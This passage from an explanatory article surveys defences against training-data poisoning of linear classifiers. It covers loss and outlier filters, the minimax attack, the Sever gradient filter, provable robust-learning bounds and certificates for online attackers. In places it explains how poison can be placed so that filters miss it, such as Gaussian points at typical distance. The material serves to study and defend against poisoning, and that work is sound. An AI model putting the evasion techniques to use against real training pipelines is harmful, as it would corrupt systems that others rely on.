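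The loss filter is a partial exception, because increasing λ changes the model it uses to score points, and some poison that used to pass then has a high loss. But the minimax attack at first became more effective against it as λ rose above 0.09. Koh and colleagues suspect that the attack had some room for error because it strictly limits the poison's loss under the target model.

### Keeping the training method secret

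Koh and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about how the defender trains. The attacker expected the defender to train an SVM to its minimum. In one experiment, the defender instead made a single pass of stochastic gradient descent. In another, the defender used the logistic loss.

All three attacks remained effective against the sphere, slab, SVD and nearest-neighbour filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. The first four filters score points from the inputs and labels alone, so the attacker's wrong guess does not change which points they delete. The loss filter scores points with a trained model, and poison designed to have a low loss under one model can have a high loss under another.

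Koh and colleagues suggest that an attacker who is unsure of the training method can require an even lower loss under the target model. In all their experiments, the attacker also knew the clean data and the test set, so the results do not show how much a defender would gain by hiding the data.

### Better outlier detectors

The sphere and slab filters are crude, and a more sophisticated detector might catch poison they miss. Koh and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because even a perfect model of the clean distribution may not stop an attacker from shifting the data's statistics. They give the Gaussian distribution as an example. With 2,048 independent features of variance 1, a typical clean point is about √2048 ≈ 45 from the mean. The attacker can put all the poison at that distance in a single direction. Each poisoned point is then exactly as probable as a typical clean point,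 so a detector that scores points one at a time by their probability cannot distinguish them. At ε = 0.03, the poison still moves the mean by 1.3 standard deviations in that direction.

Their other reason comes from adversarial examples, inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier fail. The methods that produce them search for realistic inputs with a high loss under a given model. The minimax attack needs the same kind of search in every round, so an attacker could probably adapt these methods to get past a detector that accepts only realistic images.

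Better detectors may also help. Tightening a fixed filter can only shrink the feasible set, so it never raises U(θ). In Koh and colleagues' experiments, even the simple slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset they attacked with gradients. Steinhardt and colleagues propose filtering text with a language model, or filtering with the covariance of the clean data. Defenders can use their calculation to evaluate any fixed filter for which they can efficiently find the feasible point with the highest loss.

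Defenders can also use extra information. Reject on Negative Impact, a method from 2008, adds each new point to a trusted dataset, retrains, and rejects the point if the model changes significantly. Another approach uses each point's arrival time and assumes that an attack lasts only a short period. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted dataset is enough. With a large one, the defender could train on the trusted data alone.

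The Gaussian attack also becomes easy to detect when all the points are analysed together. In the example with 2,048 features, the poison raises the variance in its direction from 1 to about 59. The Sever algorithm checks for this kind of high variance, but in the gradients instead of the inputs.

### Minimising mistakes directly

Another approach is to change the learner. If it minimised the number of training mistakes (the 0-1 loss) instead of the hinge loss, each poisoned point could add at most one mistake, and the attack could raise the clean training error by at most ε.

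Koh and colleagues give the added error as ε/(1 − ε), which is correct if ε is the fraction of the whole training set that is poisoned. If that fraction is q, there are q/(1 − q) poisoned points for every clean one. With 3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, q is about 0.029, and both versions of the formula allow 3 extra percentage points of error, whereas the strongest attack on an SVM trained on Enron added about 21 percentage points.

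Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* that the limit doubles if the attacker replaces clean points instead of adding new ones. Suppose some linear classifier fits all n clean points and the attacker replaces a share η of them. The learner's model makes at most ηn mistakes on the data it receives, but all of them could be on clean points. It could also misclassify the ηn clean points that the attacker removed, which makes 2ηn mistakes in total. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) shows how to convert a learner that withstands added points into one that withstands replacements, with about η more error.

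*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that a learner can guarantee a lower error by randomising its predictions. If the attacker controls a share η of the training set, the lowest error a deterministic classifier can guarantee is about η/(1 − η), and a randomised classifier can halve this. Randomising helps because the attacker can make the data equally consistent with two classifiers that disagree about some inputs. A fixed prediction on those inputs might always be wrong, while a coin flip is wrong only half the time. These results assume that some classifier in the chosen class fits all the clean data.

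Blanc's algorithm reaches this error by repeatedly calling a routine that minimises training mistakes, but no efficient routine is known for linear classifiers. Most small changes to θ leave the number of mistakes unchanged and the rest make it jump, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimise it. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2009 that even if some linear classifier gets 99% of the labels right, finding one that gets 51% right is NP-hard in the worst case.

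Koh and colleagues note that real datasets may be easier than the worst case. They also suggest, as a compromise, a smooth loss with an upper bound, which would limit the harm a distant point could do. Such a loss cannot be convex, so an attacker might be able to trap training in a bad local minimum.

### Filtering by gradients with Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, keep the convex loss and look for points that pull the model in the same direction. Poison affects a trained model only through the sum of its gradients, so a small number of points can move the model far only if their gradients are large and aligned. Sever repeats five steps:

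1. Train the model on the current data.
2. Compute the gradient of each point's loss at the trained model and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most, which is the top singular vector of their matrix.
4. Score each point by the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
5. Delete points with the highest scores and return to step 1.

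The theoretical version uses a random cut-off and stops when the scores are small enough. The experiments deleted a fixed share of each class for a fixed number of rounds. Clustering helps poison get past a nearest-neighbour filter, but it is a disadvantage for the attacker here because copies of a point all have the same gradient.

Sever's main theorem assumes that, for every allowed model, the gradients of the clean points have variance at most σ² in every direction. Under this assumption, Sever finds, with probability at least 9/10, a model where the slope of the true average loss is at most of order σ√ε, plus the training routine's own error. The bound does not grow with the number of features.

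The square root comes from how much variance the poison can add without being detected. If a share ε of the points are poisoned and have gradients of size t along v, they add about εt² to the variance in that direction. The filter cannot reliably detect them while the added variance is below about σ², so t can be as large as σ/√ε. The poison then shifts the average gradient by εt = σ√ε.

For the hinge and logistic losses, a related theorem guarantees a test loss within order ε^(1/4) of the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. It requires about d/ε training points and assumes that the inputs have limited variance and that few of them lie near any one hyperplane. The theorem guarantees little on real data. At ε = 0.03, ε^(1/4) is already 0.42 before multiplying by the unknown constant, and d/ε for Enron is about 170,000, but the dataset has only 4,137 e-mails.

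In practice Sever did much better than this. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it on SVMs using Koh and colleagues' attack method with many settings. They compared it with filters based on distance, loss and gradient length, and with RANSAC, which trains on random subsets of the data. On synthetic Gaussian data with 500 features, the clean error was 5.8%. An attack with ε = 0.015 raised the error above 30% under the loss filter, while no attack up to ε = 0.03 raised it above 9.05% under Sever.

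On Enron, the highest error at ε = 0.01 was 7.34% under Sever and between 13.43% and 20.48% under the other methods. At ε = 0.03, Sever's error stayed below about 7% for 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.53% for one of the other six. In those six attacks, the model initially fitted some of the poisoned points, which therefore had zero gradients and low scores. Once Sever had deleted other poisoned points, the retrained model misclassified the remaining ones and their scores rose. A third round of deletion reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six.

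These results are promising but do not settle whether Sever is safe on Enron. Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded, and they used the true value of ε to choose the share of points to delete. They also selected the attack settings that hurt Sever most, but the attack method was designed to evade other filters. Koh and colleagues suggest designing attacks against Sever. The minimax algorithm for fixed filters cannot provide an upper bound, because the points that Sever deletes depend on the trained model.

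### Provable guarantees up to 2026

Some related defences give each training point a weight instead of deleting it. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) minimises a hinge loss with weights chosen to limit the influence of corrupted points. The method tolerates a constant share of poison, however small the target error, if the clean classes are separated by a margin and their distribution meets certain conditions. The constant in the proof is 2⁻³², less than one point in four billion, so the datasets used for poisoning experiments are too small to contain even one poisoned point at that rate.

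Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, traces part of this weakness to checking only the variance. An attacker who controls a share η of the data can hide the poison among genuine clusters at a distance σ/√η from the centre. The poison then adds only about σ² to the variance but has an influence of order √η, as in the calculation for Sever. It stands out in the fourth moment, the average fourth power of the distance. Checking moments up to order 2t reduces the poison's influence to order η^(1 − 1/(2t)). At η = 0.03, this is 0.17 for the variance and 0.07 for the fourth moment, ignoring a constant that grows with t. The computing time also grows quickly with t, and the share of poison the method can tolerate stays well below one half.

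Klivans and colleagues proved in September 2026 that an efficient algorithm can get within any chosen tolerance α of the best possible error, η, when the attacker replaces a share η of the points. Earlier efficient methods guaranteed an error of 2η at best. The result covers linear classifiers when the inputs have a known Gaussian distribution, and the learner also needs a clean sample of unlabelled inputs. Its predictions are randomized, as in Blanc's method.

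"Efficient" here means that the running time is polynomial in the number of features d for a fixed α. For a linear classifier, the running time is d raised to a power of about 1/α², up to logarithmic factors. At α = 0.1 the power is around 100, so the algorithm is far too slow for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) gives an algorithm that avoids this growth and tolerates changes to both features and labels. But it assumes that every feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, which is far from true of words in e-mails or reviews.

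### Attackers who react during training

All of these methods assume that the attacker chooses the poison before training starts. Bose and colleagues' certificate also covers an attacker who reacts to each update of the model and poisons each new point with probability ε. To compute their general bound for linear classifiers, they choose λ to be a quadratic function of the model.

The learner takes one gradient step on the hinge loss for each new point, with a penalty of weight s, and all inputs have length at most 1. The penalty shrinks θ at every step, which keeps its length below 1/s whatever the attacker does. The loss therefore cannot exceed 1 + 1/s, but this simple limit is between 18 and 334 for the penalties tested. The quadratic function leads to a convex problem whose solution takes the clean data into account. Making the problem convex involves relaxing the condition that decides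 whether each clean point has a positive loss, so the certificate may still be higher than the true worst case.

Bose and colleagues also use the certificate to choose the learning rate and the penalty. Using similar tasks with clean data, they look for settings where the clean loss plus a multiple of the certificate is low. For example, they choose settings on pairs of digits such as 4 and 9 or 5 and 8, then test them on 1 and 7. A defender can then choose the amount of regularisation without assuming that more is safer.

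Tests of the method used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10, with ε between 1% and 5%. The attacks used label flips, a single large gradient step or several small ones, and always caused a loss below the certificate. In another experiment, a linear model learned to predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and correctness. Poorly chosen settings had higher certificates in that experiment and were also more vulnerable to the attacks.
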